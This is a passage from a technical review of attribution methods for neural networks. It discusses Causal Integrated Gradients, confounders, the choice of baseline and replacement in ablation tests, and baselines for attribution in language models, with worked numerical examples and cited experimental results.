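In the example above, the baseline is (0, 0) and the surrogate is s₂ = 2x₁. At each point (α, 3α) on the line, the surrogate predicts 2α for x₂, which leaves a residual of α. So x₂ increases at a rate of 3 with respect to α, of which 2 comes from x₁ and 1 comes from its own residual.

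- For x₂, the slope of F is 1 and the residual moves by 1, so the direct term is 1. It has no children.
- For x₁, the slope of F is 0, so the direct term is 0. The indirect term is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

The attributions are (2, 1), the same as the asymmetric Shapley values, while plain integrated gradients gives (0, 3).

*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a related idea with a relay race. If the second runner receives the baton late and then loses more time, only the additional delay is that runner's own contribution. The paper's method divides the variation in a model's output across many inputs, whereas Michiels and colleagues explain single predictions.

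Michiels and colleagues' method changes only how credit is divided at each point on the path. They describe it as routing the path along the causal graph, but it visits the same points as the ordinary straight line, including any off-distribution inputs.

### Which axioms survive

Completeness holds because the method only moves credit from a child to its parents. In the example, the attributions sum to 3 with or without the graph. Completeness holds even when the surrogate is bad, so checking it cannot detect a bad surrogate.

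The dummy axiom fails, since x₁ receives an attribution of 2 even though the model does not use it. Michiels and colleagues accept this because they want to find causes that act through other features. Linearity and implementation invariance hold as long as the graph and the surrogates stay the same. Symmetry applies only to features with equivalent places in the graph.

Sensitivity(a) holds for the direct term but can fail for the total. Let F = x₂ − 2x₁, with the same surrogate, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). Only x₁ changes, and the output falls by 2. The direct term of x₁ is −2 and its indirect term is 2, so its total is 0. The whole −2 is attributed to x₂, even though x₂ did not change, because x₂ is 2 lower than expected given x₁. A user who reads the −2 as the effect of a change in x₂ would be wrong.

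The choice of baseline matters as much as before. With the baseline (2, 4) instead of (0, 0), the attributions for F = x₂ at (1, 3) are −2 and 1. The first is negative because the cause, x₁, is lower than in the baseline, and the second is positive because x₂ is higher than expected from x₁. A mild December day could similarly be explained as cold because of the season but warm for December.

Long causal chains are another problem, because the formula above gives credit only one arrow upstream. If x₁ affects x₂, x₂ affects x₃ and the model uses only x₃, then x₁ gets no credit. Michiels and colleagues add a term for chains of two arrows, but their software doesn't handle longer chains, so a root cause three arrows away from the only feature the model uses would still get zero.

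Within this range, the method strongly favours root causes. If x₁ completely determines x₂, then x₂ gets zero attribution even when it is the only feature the model uses. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that this may undervalue intermediate features. That would be a drawback for a doctor who can treat a patient's high blood pressure but not the inherited condition that causes it.

### Suppressors

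A correct graph can remove the credit that integrated gradients gives to suppressors. In the breakfast example of Martin and Haufe, carbohydrate raises the blood-sugar reading by 0.4 per gram. With their numbers, the score of an ideal model, before its conversion into a probability, is about

F = 0.4 × (reading − 0.4 × carbohydrate − 109)

Suppose a patient ate 100 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast and has a reading of 125, and the baseline is no breakfast and a reading of 85. The score is −9.6 in both cases. Plain integrated gradients gives 16 to the reading and −16 to the carbohydrate. In the causal version, breakfast explains the whole rise of 40 in the reading, so the reading's residual does not change and its attribution is 0. The carbohydrate's direct term of −16 and indirect term of 16 also add up to 0. If a patient with the same reading had eaten nothing, the reading would get 16,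 because breakfast could not explain the rise.

The two terms cancel only if the model corrects fully for breakfast. If it made only half the correction, the carbohydrate's total would be 8, which is reasonable because eating breakfast would then raise the model's score.

Causal Shapley values do not achieve this. When Martin and Haufe computed them for the same example, high carbohydrate intake still counted against diabetes. In half of the orders, the reading is set first, and setting carbohydrate intake after that can only lower the score.

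Their own method, cc-Shapley, gives the carbohydrate an attribution of zero. It measures how much a feature's value helps predict the target while an intervention holds the other features at chosen values. Forcing the reading to a set value breaks its connection with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast no longer helps predict the disease. However, cc-Shapley describes the target rather than a particular model, and its values generally do not satisfy completeness.

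### Known causal effects

Michiels and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data with 100 to 1,000 features and known causal relations. The target was a weighted sum of a random fifth of the features plus noise, and they trained a Lasso model to predict it. For each feature, they calculated how much changing it from its baseline to its input value would change the model's expected output, including through its effects on other features. They checked whether each attribution method ranked the features in the same order as this calculation.

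For root causes, Causal Integrated Gradients agreed almost perfectly with the true ranking. Causal Shapley values came close but took hours, while Causal Integrated Gradients took minutes. Plain integrated gradients and conditional Shapley values did much worse. The main test used the true relations between features, but learned surrogates for them did nearly as well.

The result for root causes holds partly by construction. In the worked example, moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the expected output by 2, which equals x₁'s attribution. Moving x₂ from 0 to 3 raises the output by 3, but x₂'s attribution is only 1. The experiment therefore shows that the method quickly computes the intended quantity for root causes, but not that users should want this quantity.

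Causal expected gradients, which averages the method over many baselines, performed worse than a single baseline for the same amount of computation. A residual may not change at a constant rate along the line, so each baseline needs several points on it. With 10 baselines, each had only 10 points, compared with 100 for the single baseline.

### Simulated gene networks

The second test used a simulator of developing cells. Each of the five simulations had 10,000 cells and 2,548 genes, including 48 transcription factors, some of which drove the cells' development. Michiels and colleagues trained a network to predict how far each cell had developed, then checked whether the attributions ranked the driving factors above other genes. On their scale, a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

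Causal Integrated Gradients scored about 98, and its best versions beat all the rival methods, including plain integrated gradients. But it used the simulator's true regulatory network, which the rivals did not have. Much of its advantage could come from information about which genes are regulators.

Michiels and colleagues tested this worry on six stages of development driven by different factors. The graph was the same for every cell, so it alone could not show which factors mattered at which stage. The causal method ranked the right factors significantly higher than other genes at all six stages. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, did so at two stages, and plain integrated gradients did so at none. This is good evidence that the causal method combines the graph with information about the individual cell.

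### Interferon stimulation

The third test used real blood cells from eight lupus patients. Some of the cells had received interferon-β, a protein that triggers defences against viruses. A network learned to distinguish treated from untreated cells using the activity of 6,941 genes. Nobody knows the complete causal graph for these cells, so Michiels and colleagues took one from OmniPath, a database of published findings. They removed 399 of its 12,136 arrows to eliminate cycles.

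The evaluation used SCENIC, another method, to infer which transcription factors responded to interferon. Causal Integrated Gradients ranked these factors higher than the competing methods did, with enrichment scores two to three times as large. It was the only method whose top five to ten genes included more of these factors than expected by chance.

Plain integrated gradients did better at finding genes whose activity differed between treated and untreated cells. Depending on the cell type, such genes made up 94% to 100% of its top ten, compared with 34% to 52% for the causal method. Michiels and colleagues explain that upstream regulators often change little themselves while causing large changes in other genes. In line with this, the causal method's share of genes with differing activity was higher a little further down its ranking.

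Their explanation is plausible, but a method that moves credit towards regulators will do well on any test that counts regulators. The experiment cannot show whether the top-ranked factors drove the response in these cells or are merely high in the database's graph. For someone who wants to know which genes changed, plain integrated gradients is better.

### When the graph is wrong

Michiels and colleagues also damaged the graph of the simulated cells by changing different shares of the arrows among the driving factors. The table gives the resulting scores. The score with the true graph was 97.8.

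| Change | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove true arrows | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reverse true arrows | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| Add false arrows | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows did the most damage. In the worked example, drawing the arrow from x₂ to x₁ changes the attributions from (2, 1) back to (0, 3). This mistake is easy to make because an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well if x₁ and r are normally distributed. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the graph from the data instead of requiring the user to supply it, but Martin and Haufe point out that finding a valid graph often takes expert knowledge.

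Added false arrows did little harm, probably because the genes they joined were uncorrelated and the surrogate learned weights near zero. But these arrows were placed at random, and a researcher is more likely to draw a false arrow between genes that do correlate, so false arrows may do more harm in practice.

The surrogates can be wrong even if the graph is right. Those used for the cells add up a separate contribution from each parent, so they miss effects that depend on a combination of parents. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, x₃ is their product, and F = x₃. Neither parent alone helps predict x₃, so the best additive surrogate always predicts 0. At the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, x₃ gets the whole output of 1. With the true relation as the surrogate, x₁ and x₂ would get 1/2 each and x₃ would get nothing. A more flexible surrogate can solve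 this.

### Unmeasured confounders

No surrogate can correct for a confounder missing from the data. Let x₁ now be the warmth of the weather and x₂ ice-cream sales, again with x₂ = 2x₁ + r. The model F = x₂ predicts burglaries from ice-cream sales alone. If the data include the weather, the attributions are (2, 1), so most of the attribution goes to the weather. Without the weather data, ice-cream sales have no parents in the graph, so their whole value counts as residual and they get a direct term of 3, as in plain integrated gradients.

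Ice-cream sales keep an attribution of 1 even when the weather is in the data, although they cause no burglaries. The graph describes how the inputs affect each other and the model's output, but it leaves out the burglaries themselves, so the method cannot use it to rule out an effect of ice cream on burglaries.

A hidden cause can also make the attributions worse than those of plain integrated gradients. Suppose an unmeasured regulator u controls two genes, with x₁ = u and x₂ = 2u + r. If someone notices the correlation and draws an arrow from x₁ to x₂, the attributions for F = x₂ at the input (1, 3) are again (2, 1). But F does not depend on x₁, and changing x₁ would not affect x₂, so the credit of 2 given to x₁ is wrong on both the model-only view and the causal one.

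Heskes and colleagues' method lets users specify that a correlation comes from a hidden common cause. Setting x₁ then leaves x₂ unchanged, and the causal Shapley values are (0, 3), as they should be. This works only if the user already suspects the hidden cause.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when a feature's effect on a model's output shows that it directly causes the target. They consider the average change in output when a yes-or-no feature switches and the other inputs stay fixed. They prove that this average is nonzero exactly for the direct causes if three main conditions hold:

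- The data include all the relevant variables.
- None of the features is an effect of the target.
- The model has learned the true probabilities, and these reflect the causal graph faithfully.

The breakfast example violates the second condition, because diabetes affects the blood-sugar reading. If some causes are missing from the data, features that cause nothing can have nonzero effects. Cheng and colleagues show that a test of association with the target can remove some, but not all, of these features, so the criterion of Haufe and colleagues is useful here. Cheng and colleagues also accept a stand-in for a missing cause as a correct answer, so ice-cream sales could be accepted in place of the weather.

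Sarpong and Commey list how attribution interacts with confounding as an open problem, and they also ask whether attributions estimate any standard causal effect. For now, a high causal attribution is best treated as a reason to run an experiment, as Michiels and colleagues recommend for the genes their method finds.

They add that their method is not meant for finding faults in a model. If a hospital's data included each patient's town, and the causal graph had an arrow from the town to the scanner mark, the method would move credit from the mark to the town. An engineer looking at the attributions might not notice that the model uses the mark.

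The table compares the three views on what attributions should describe, using integrated gradients for the first, activation patterns for the second and Causal Integrated Gradients for the third.

| Feature | Model only | Association with the target | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded feature that the model uses | Gets credit | Gets credit | Gets credit, but shares it with the confounder if the data and graph include it |
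| Suppressor that the model uses | Gets credit or blame | Gets none if the model cancels the noise fully | Gets none if the model cancels the noise fully and the graph has the right arrow |
| Upstream cause that the model ignores | Gets none | Gets credit if it correlates with the output | Gets credit if it acts through features that the model uses |

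## How much the baseline changes the result, and whether tests can choose one

Switching from one sensible baseline to another can change the whole explanation, so people can't simply use a default. On photographs, the choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of path. Researchers have tried to find the best baseline by experiment, but most of these experiments also need a baseline, and they tend to give better scores to attributions computed from a similar one. Researchers can use an experiment to choose between baselines only after they have decided which question they want to answer with the attributions.

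### Three explanations of one year

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the global average temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. They explained its prediction for 2022 using three baselines.

- With a baseline of zero, the attributions show why the network predicted 15.4 degrees rather than 0. They cover much of the tropics and subtropics, where sunlight and the greenhouse effect keep temperatures high.
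- With the average of 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, they show which regions made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period. Land and mid-latitude oceans stand out.
- With 2025 as the baseline, they show why 2022 was 0.3 degrees cooler, and they are small.

All three explanations are legitimate, but the first would mislead someone who wanted to know where the warming had happened, so the choice of baseline matters here.

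### Ablation tests

The removal tests in earlier sections are also called ablation tests. If the output falls sharply when the researcher removes the top-ranked features, that is evidence for the attributions. The researcher has to replace the removed features with something, such as black, blur or noise. Papers often call these values a baseline too, but "replacement" is clearer because it distinguishes them from the baseline used to compute the attributions.

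The test has two common forms. Suppose that we rank n features from the highest attribution to the lowest, and let i run from 1 to n:

Deletion = (1/n) × Σᵢ F(x with the top i features replaced)

Insertion = (1/n) × Σᵢ F(x with all but the top i features replaced)

Deletion starts with the full input and removes features, so a good ranking gives a low score. Insertion starts with only replacement values and restores the features, so a good ranking gives a high score. Kim and colleagues compared paths using DiffID, which is the insertion score minus the deletion score. If both tests use the same replacement, a random ranking gets a DiffID of about 0 on average.

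Deletion and insertion tests usually use different baselines. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel note in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) that the standard procedure sets pixels to zero for deletion but starts from a blurred image for insertion.

Møller and colleagues also trained a network to produce attributions that score well on these tests. This is reasonable if one accepts the tests as the definition of a good attribution, but a high score is then no longer independent evidence that an attribution is good. They also show that one ranking can give the best set of features at every size if each best set contains the next smaller one. This condition can fail when features interact. Suppose a model outputs 3 if x₂ and x₃ are both present, and otherwise 1 if x₁ is present. The best single feature is x₁, but the best pair is x₂ and x₃, so no ranking gives the best set at both sizes.

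### The 2020 comparison

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee ran ablation tests on 1,000 photographs that an ImageNet network had classified correctly. They ranked the pixels using each of their alternative baselines, with a random ranking as a control, and replaced the top pixels with the mean or a blurred copy of the image. The output fell faster when the ranking used training images or uniform noise as baselines than it did with most of the others. A blurred baseline did equally well when the test also replaced pixels with blur.

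Neighbouring pixels reveal a lot about a missing one, so they also tried replacing a whole box around the centre of mass of the attributions. All the baselines did about equally well on this test, and only slightly better than random attributions, probably because objects tend to be in the middle of photographs, where the centre of mass of random attributions also lies.

Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline, and they had several doubts about these results. They wondered whether the uniform noise baseline would do even better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise. They had given every baseline the same number of samples, although baselines drawn from a distribution need more, and had chosen the strength of the blur somewhat arbitrarily. They also shared the worry, described earlier, that the network might just be reacting to unfamiliar photographs.

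Some researchers deal with unfamiliar inputs by removing the top features from all the data and training a new network. If its accuracy is much lower, the features were informative. But suppose two features are nearly identical and the original model uses only the first, so correct attributions give that feature all the credit. After it is removed, the new network uses the second and does just as well, which makes the correct attributions look bad. Retraining therefore measures which features carry information about the target, whether or not the original model uses them.

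### Black, average or blurred

Kim and colleagues measured how much the baseline matters for three path methods on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet18 network. The table gives the DiffID scores, for which higher is better.

| Path | Black baseline | Average colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
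| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred one nearly doubled the score of integrated gradients, a bigger gain than switching to the guided path and keeping the black baseline. The score of Spectral Integrated Gradients varied least with the choice of baseline.

The order of the methods also changes. Spectral comes first with a black or blurred baseline, but Guided comes first with the average colour. With a blurred baseline, the straight line beats Guided, and Spectral's lead over the straight line shrinks from 0.189 to 0.010. Much of the newer paths' advantage in the tests described earlier may therefore be over the straight line from black, rather than over the straight line in general.

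Blur Integrated Gradients scored 0.312 in the main comparison by Kim and colleagues. Integrated gradients along a straight line scored 0.304 with a blurred baseline. The two blurs may differ in strength, but most of the method's gain seems to come from its baseline.

These figures are good evidence that the baseline affects the scores, but weaker evidence that people should use a blurred baseline. The standard insertion test starts from a blurred image, so it may favour attributions computed from a blurred baseline.

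### The test needs a baseline too

For a linear model, this circularity is exact. If feature i has weight wᵢ, replacing its value xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is also the attribution that integrated gradients gives the feature with baseline r. Deleting features in order of these attributions removes those with the largest effects first, so no other ranking can get a better deletion score with replacement r.

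For example, the model F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ outputs 14 at the input (2, 4). With baseline (0, 0), the attributions are (6, 8), so x₂ ranks first. If the average input is (0, 3) and we use that as the baseline, the attributions are (6, 2), so x₁ ranks first. The table shows the output after each removal.

| Baseline of the attributions | Test replaces with (0, 0) | Test replaces with (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
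| (0, 0), removes x₂ first | 14, 6, 0 | 14, 12, 6 |
| (0, 3), removes x₁ first | 14, 8, 0 | 14, 8, 6 |

The output falls faster in the first step when the baseline matches the replacement. Each baseline wins its own test.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove this for linear models when the replacement is zero. They also consider adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, and conclude that ranking features by the plain gradient is best in that case. Their sign is wrong, because adding a positive number to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the best ranking for deletion is the reverse of theirs. But their main point still holds, because the best ranking with noise depends only on the weights, whereas with zeros it also depends on the features' values.

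They then tested several attribution methods on an ImageNet network, using 14,000 explanations and 11 replacements, including zeros, random colours, noise, the data set's average colour and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed a lot with the replacement, so a researcher could favour a method by choosing the replacement.

The rankings by insertion score were much more stable. However, judging by the network's internal features, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly close. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion mainly favours methods that quickly bring the network back to familiar images. That would explain the stability without making the test a better measure of what the network uses. On a second network, a vision transformer, the insertion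 rankings were less stable.

Subtracting one score from the other does not stop the rankings from depending on the replacement. Picard and colleagues found this when they computed the difference for 12 methods and 10 replacements. Their result counts against Kim and colleagues' claim that this difference, called DiffID, cancels the distortions caused by altering images.

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information without producing strange images, but none of the 11 they tested did both. The network assigned a class with high confidence to many images that consisted entirely of replacement values. Filling the gaps with realistic content from a generative model can restore the information that was removed. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator may replace the snow with more snow, and the network's output will not fall.

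To solve this, they construct an image for each network that produces almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This image balanced the two aims better than the other replacements did. The measurement partly guarantees this result, because they judged how much information was removed from how weak the network's outputs became, and those outputs depend directly on that layer.

A bad replacement can also stop a test from distinguishing good attributions from random ones. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared attribution methods, not including integrated gradients, on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. With black patches as the replacement, a random ranking had a deletion score of 0.355 and the best method had 0.346, where lower is better. With attention masking, which makes the transformer skip a patch, the random ranking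 scored 0.512 and the best methods 0.336. The top method also changed with the replacement, but the top two were so close that this could be chance.

Attention masking simulates a missing patch better than filling the patch with any colour. But it works only in certain networks, and a test based on it favours attributions that estimate how the output would change if the network had not received the patch.

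### When the question is fixed

Particle physicists often have a clearer question than people who classify photographs. They want to know what distinguishes the rare collisions they are looking for, called the signal, from the far more common background. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, simulated about a million events and trained a small network to recognise those that produced a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks. They compared three baselines:

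- a list of zeros
- 200 background events, 20 from each of ten physical processes, with the attributions averaged equally
- the same 200 events, weighted by how often each process occurs.

Zero is a strange choice here because some of the features can never be zero, and for an angle it means a particular direction.

For each baseline, Bardhan and colleagues averaged the attributions over 5,000 signal events, ranked the features, and trained new networks on only the top k. Both background baselines led to more accurate networks than the zero baseline up to about 15 features, after which the difference disappeared. Weighting the processes helped only slightly. The physicists had also expected the momentum of a detected lepton and the missing energy to be among the top features, but with the zero baseline they were not.

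Retraining needs no replacement values, so this test avoids the circularity of ablation. It is good evidence that background events are the better baseline for finding features that separate signal from background. It does not show that this baseline describes the original network better, because the retrained networks could use the features differently. Bardhan and colleagues also tried an ablation test and found no clear pattern, which they attributed to overlapping information in the features. With the equally weighted background baseline, some jet masses still ranked in the top five, although they hardly separate signal from background.

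*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies similar reasoning to microscope slides, using patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline for slides with tumours. Both studies examine what separates two groups, whereas the baseline described earlier, a healthy version of the same patient, is used to examine an individual.

Even when the true equations behind the data are known, a baseline must still be chosen. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tests attribution methods on a network that forecasts the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. It puts the true slopes from the equations into each method's formula to calculate separate target attributions for each kind of method. Integrated gradients used the average state as its baseline, while another family of methods implicitly compared the input with zero. With one exception, the sizes of the attributions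 had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the targets for their own family, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the targets for the other.

### Replacing every connection

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) checked attributions against the measured effect of every single replacement. The model was a motion-detecting network with wiring based on a map of the fruit fly's visual system. It has 604 types of connection, each from one cell type to another. The attributions went to these connections instead of to pixels, so the path increased their strengths from zero to their trained values.

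Dhawan replaced the signal in each type of connection in turn and measured how much the network's response changed. The experiment covered ten trained versions of the model and two responses, one to ordinary motion and one to a pattern whose reversing contrast makes motion seem to go backwards. The replacement was zero, the connection's average signal during other films, or its signal during the film used for the other response. For the last two, Dhawan also adapted integrated gradients so that the path started from the same signals.

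The table gives the results for integrated gradients. The rank correlations compare the attributions of all 604 connections with their measured effects. The last column is the probability that one of the 20 most influential connections gets a higher attribution than one chosen at random from the rest.

| Path starts from | Experiment replaces with | Rank correlation, ordinary motion | Rank correlation, reversed motion | Finding the top 20 |
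|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 |
| Zero | Average signal | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 |
| Average signal | Average signal | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 |
| Zero | Signal from the other film | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 |
| Signal from the other film | Signal from the other film | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 |

The most influential connections tended to get high attributions whichever baseline Dhawan used, although only about half of the true top 20 were in the top 20 by attribution. The rest of the ranking was almost useless when the baseline did not match the experiment. Dhawan concludes that the sizes of the attributions are meaningful only for the intervention they were designed for.

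A matching baseline did not always produce a high correlation, as the result of 0.118 shows. In six of the ten models, the response to reversed motion was tiny, which makes relative changes in it unreliable. Integrated gradients also changes all the connections together, while the experiment changes one at a time. Edge attribution patching, a simpler method, uses a single gradient of the intact network. When Dhawan matched it to the average-signal experiment, its correlations were 0.884 and 0.860, perhaps because it stays closer to a network with only one change.

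The replacement needs to be chosen carefully even when it looks neutral. Dhawan replaced connections with their average signal during the same film, then searched for small groups of connections that could reproduce the network's behaviour on their own. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, and the groups it found had a median of only 4.5 connections. But only three of those 16 groups contained any route from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The averages had leaked information about the film, so the connections that were meant to be removed were still contributing to the network's behaviour.

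Someone who plans to cut a connection should therefore use zero as the baseline, while someone studying how the connection responds to a particular film should use its average signal during other films. An experiment can check the attributions in both cases, because it is clear what should replace the signal. The question of which pixels in a photograph are important leaves the replacement unspecified, so the experimenter has to choose one before running an ablation test.

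## Baselines and paths in language models

Critics object that the straight-line path passes through off-distribution inputs. Language models are a good test of this objection because text, unlike a photograph that can be gradually faded, is discrete, and no word lies halfway between "dog" and "bank". The evidence so far suggests that such halfway points do not spoil the attributions by themselves, since integrated gradients works fairly well on the internal parts of language models when both ends of the path are real text. But with an all-zero baseline, averaging gradients along the line often did worse than using a single gradient.

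### How a path runs through text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In BERT-base, the list has 768 numbers. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from the baseline embeddings to the embeddings of the input. At stage α, token i is at bᵢ + α(xᵢ − bᵢ), where xᵢ is its embedding and bᵢ is its baseline embedding, and α is the same for every token. Hardly any of the points between the two ends are embeddings of real tokens.

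The method gives every number in an embedding its own attribution, which is too much detail to be useful, so people usually add up the attributions within each token. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) writes the result as a dot product:

score of token i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average gradient for token i)

The token scores still sum to the model's output for the text minus its output at the baseline. Suppose a token has the embedding (2, 3), a baseline of (0, 0) and average slopes of 1 and −1. Its two attributions are 2 and −3, which sum to a score of −1. Some researchers instead use the length of the vector (2, −3), which is about 3.6. These scores lose the sign and no longer add up to the change in output.

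Some methods for text change the path. Discretized Integrated Gradients, by Sanyal and Ren, picks points close to the embeddings of real words, much as some adaptive paths for images stay close to real data. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) left it out of their comparison of methods because it requires a lot of computation and had shown no consistent improvement on RoBERTa, the BERT-like model they used.

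*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. Because only one token moves, completeness makes its score equal to the change in output between the two ends of the path, so the points in between have no effect on it. Running the model twice, with and without the word, would give the same number. However, the scores no longer sum to the total change in output. In the product example, they would sum to twice that change.

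### Zero, padding or mask?

Researchers commonly use one of four baselines for text:

- a list of zeros
- the average of all the embeddings
- the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short texts so that a batch of texts has equal length
- the embedding of the mask token, which stands for a hidden word when models such as BERT learn to fill in gaps.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* argues for using the mask token as the baseline. The padding embedding is not trained, so it could happen to lie close to some words and far from others, whereas the mask embedding is trained to stand in for any word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask, but on the grounds that the output at the baseline should be close to zero. It measures the output for texts that consist only of mask tokens or only of padding.

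| Text consists of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| Masks | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The paper suggests that padding does worse because training changes its embedding, which contradicts the argument in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*. Either way, training doesn't make padding mean "no word here". But as the product example showed, an output near zero is a weak reason to choose a baseline. The mask isn't neutral for very short texts either.

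The mask has another limitation in models like BERT. Their training includes the mask embedding but hides only about 15% of the tokens at a time, so a text made entirely of masks is still off-distribution.

Users must also decide how to handle the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Aghababaei and colleagues keep these tokens in the baseline, so the tokens receive zero attribution and integrated gradients divides the whole change in output among the words.

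### Large gradients near the zero baseline

Models that predict the next token, such as LLaMA, usually have no trained mask token, so people often use zeros as the baseline. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) show what can go wrong in *Jacobian Scopes*, using an example where LLaMA-3.2 predicts whether a person is "liberal" or "conservative". When they measured the size of the gradient at the actual text, "Columbia" stood out as the main reason for "liberal". They then used integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 20 steps, scoring each token by the norm of its attribution vector. The first few tokens got much higher scores, and "Columbia" no longer stood out.

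To find out why, Liu and colleagues plotted the gradients at several points on the line. About 1% of the way from the baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first tokens, falling off roughly exponentially with position. They attributed this to attention sinks, which are early tokens that receive a lot of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. These large gradients dominated the average. Further along the line, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

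This diagnosis is based on a single example. It also assumes that "Columbia" is the right answer, which is plausible but could not be checked against a known mechanism.

Another likely reason for the large gradients is normalisation. LLaMA rescales each token's list of numbers to a standard size before processing it. Take a token with two numbers and the function

F = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²)

The output is 0.6 at (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.03, 0.04), because it depends only on the input's direction. But the slopes are 10 times as large at the second point as at the first, and 100 times as large at the third, because the same small step changes the direction more. Real models add a small constant that stops the slopes from growing without limit.

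The example also shows a problem with using lengths as scores. At stage α, the two numbers contribute 0.384/α and −0.384/α. They sum to zero, but the length of the vector they form grows as α shrinks. In a full model, the contributions would not cancel exactly. Still, some of the excess weight that Liu and colleagues found could come from their unsigned scores rather than from the path.

### A single gradient against the whole line

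Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test on six language models, with 1,000 passages from each of two data sets. One is LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and the other is a German-to-English translation task. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell.

One of the rival methods, input × gradient, multiplies each embedding by the gradient at the actual text. It has the same implicit zero baseline and unsigned scores as the version of integrated gradients it is compared with, so the two differ only in whether the gradient is taken at the actual text or averaged along the line from the baseline to the text. The table summarizes the fall in log-probability, so higher values are better.

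| Model | LAMBADA: whole line | LAMBADA: single gradient | Translation: whole line | Translation: single gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

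The whole line did clearly worse in six of the twelve comparisons, about equally well in five, and better in one. In that one, Gemma-3 4B on translation, it beat every other method tested, including the new ones Liu and colleagues propose.

The result also depends on what the tokens are replaced with. With padding instead of zeros, the differences for the two Gemma models almost disappeared, while integrating along the whole line did worse than using the single gradient in all four LLaMA comparisons. So the evidence against the line from zero is fairly good for LLaMA, absent for Qwen and unclear for Gemma. All three families normalise their embeddings, so normalisation cannot fully explain why their results differ. Liu and colleagues suspect that the details of a model's attention matter.

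Their 20 points may also have been too few. The first was 5% of the way along the line, so these scores left out the very large gradients at 1%. If the gradients change quickly near the baseline, using more points could give different, possibly worse, attributions.

### A model that learned what "nothing here" means

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, try to remove the problem through training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked tokens. The share of tokens masked in each block of training text varies at random from none to all, so training includes blocks that are mostly or entirely masked. They use the mask embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients because it is a learned representation of "no information at this position".

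This justification for a baseline is better than most because it rests on how the model was trained rather than on what looks empty to people. Madsen and colleagues also say that the path runs through states the model was trained on, but this is true only of its endpoints. In training, each position holds either a word or a mask, never a mixture of the two.

Even with a good baseline, the mixtures can distort attributions. The function F = x₁ + 6x₁x₂(1 − x₂), from the discussion of guided paths, responds to x₂ only between 0 and 1, yet the straight line gives attributions of (2, −1). If 0 stands for a masked word and 1 for a visible one, training on all four combinations of 0 and 1 would not prevent such attributions.

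Whether this affects Steerling-8B depends on how many tokens move at once. The formula that Madsen and colleagues print shows a single token moving from the mask to its actual embedding. If the other tokens stay in place, as in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, the score is the change in output when we mask that token. Both ends of the path are the kind of input the model was trained on, and the points between them do not affect the score. In the example, this gives the sensible scores (1, 0). If all the tokens move together, the points in between do affect how much credit each token gets.

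Mask training supports the Shapley value more strongly than the straight-line path, because the Shapley value uses only texts in which some tokens are masked and the rest are visible, the kind of text this model was trained on.

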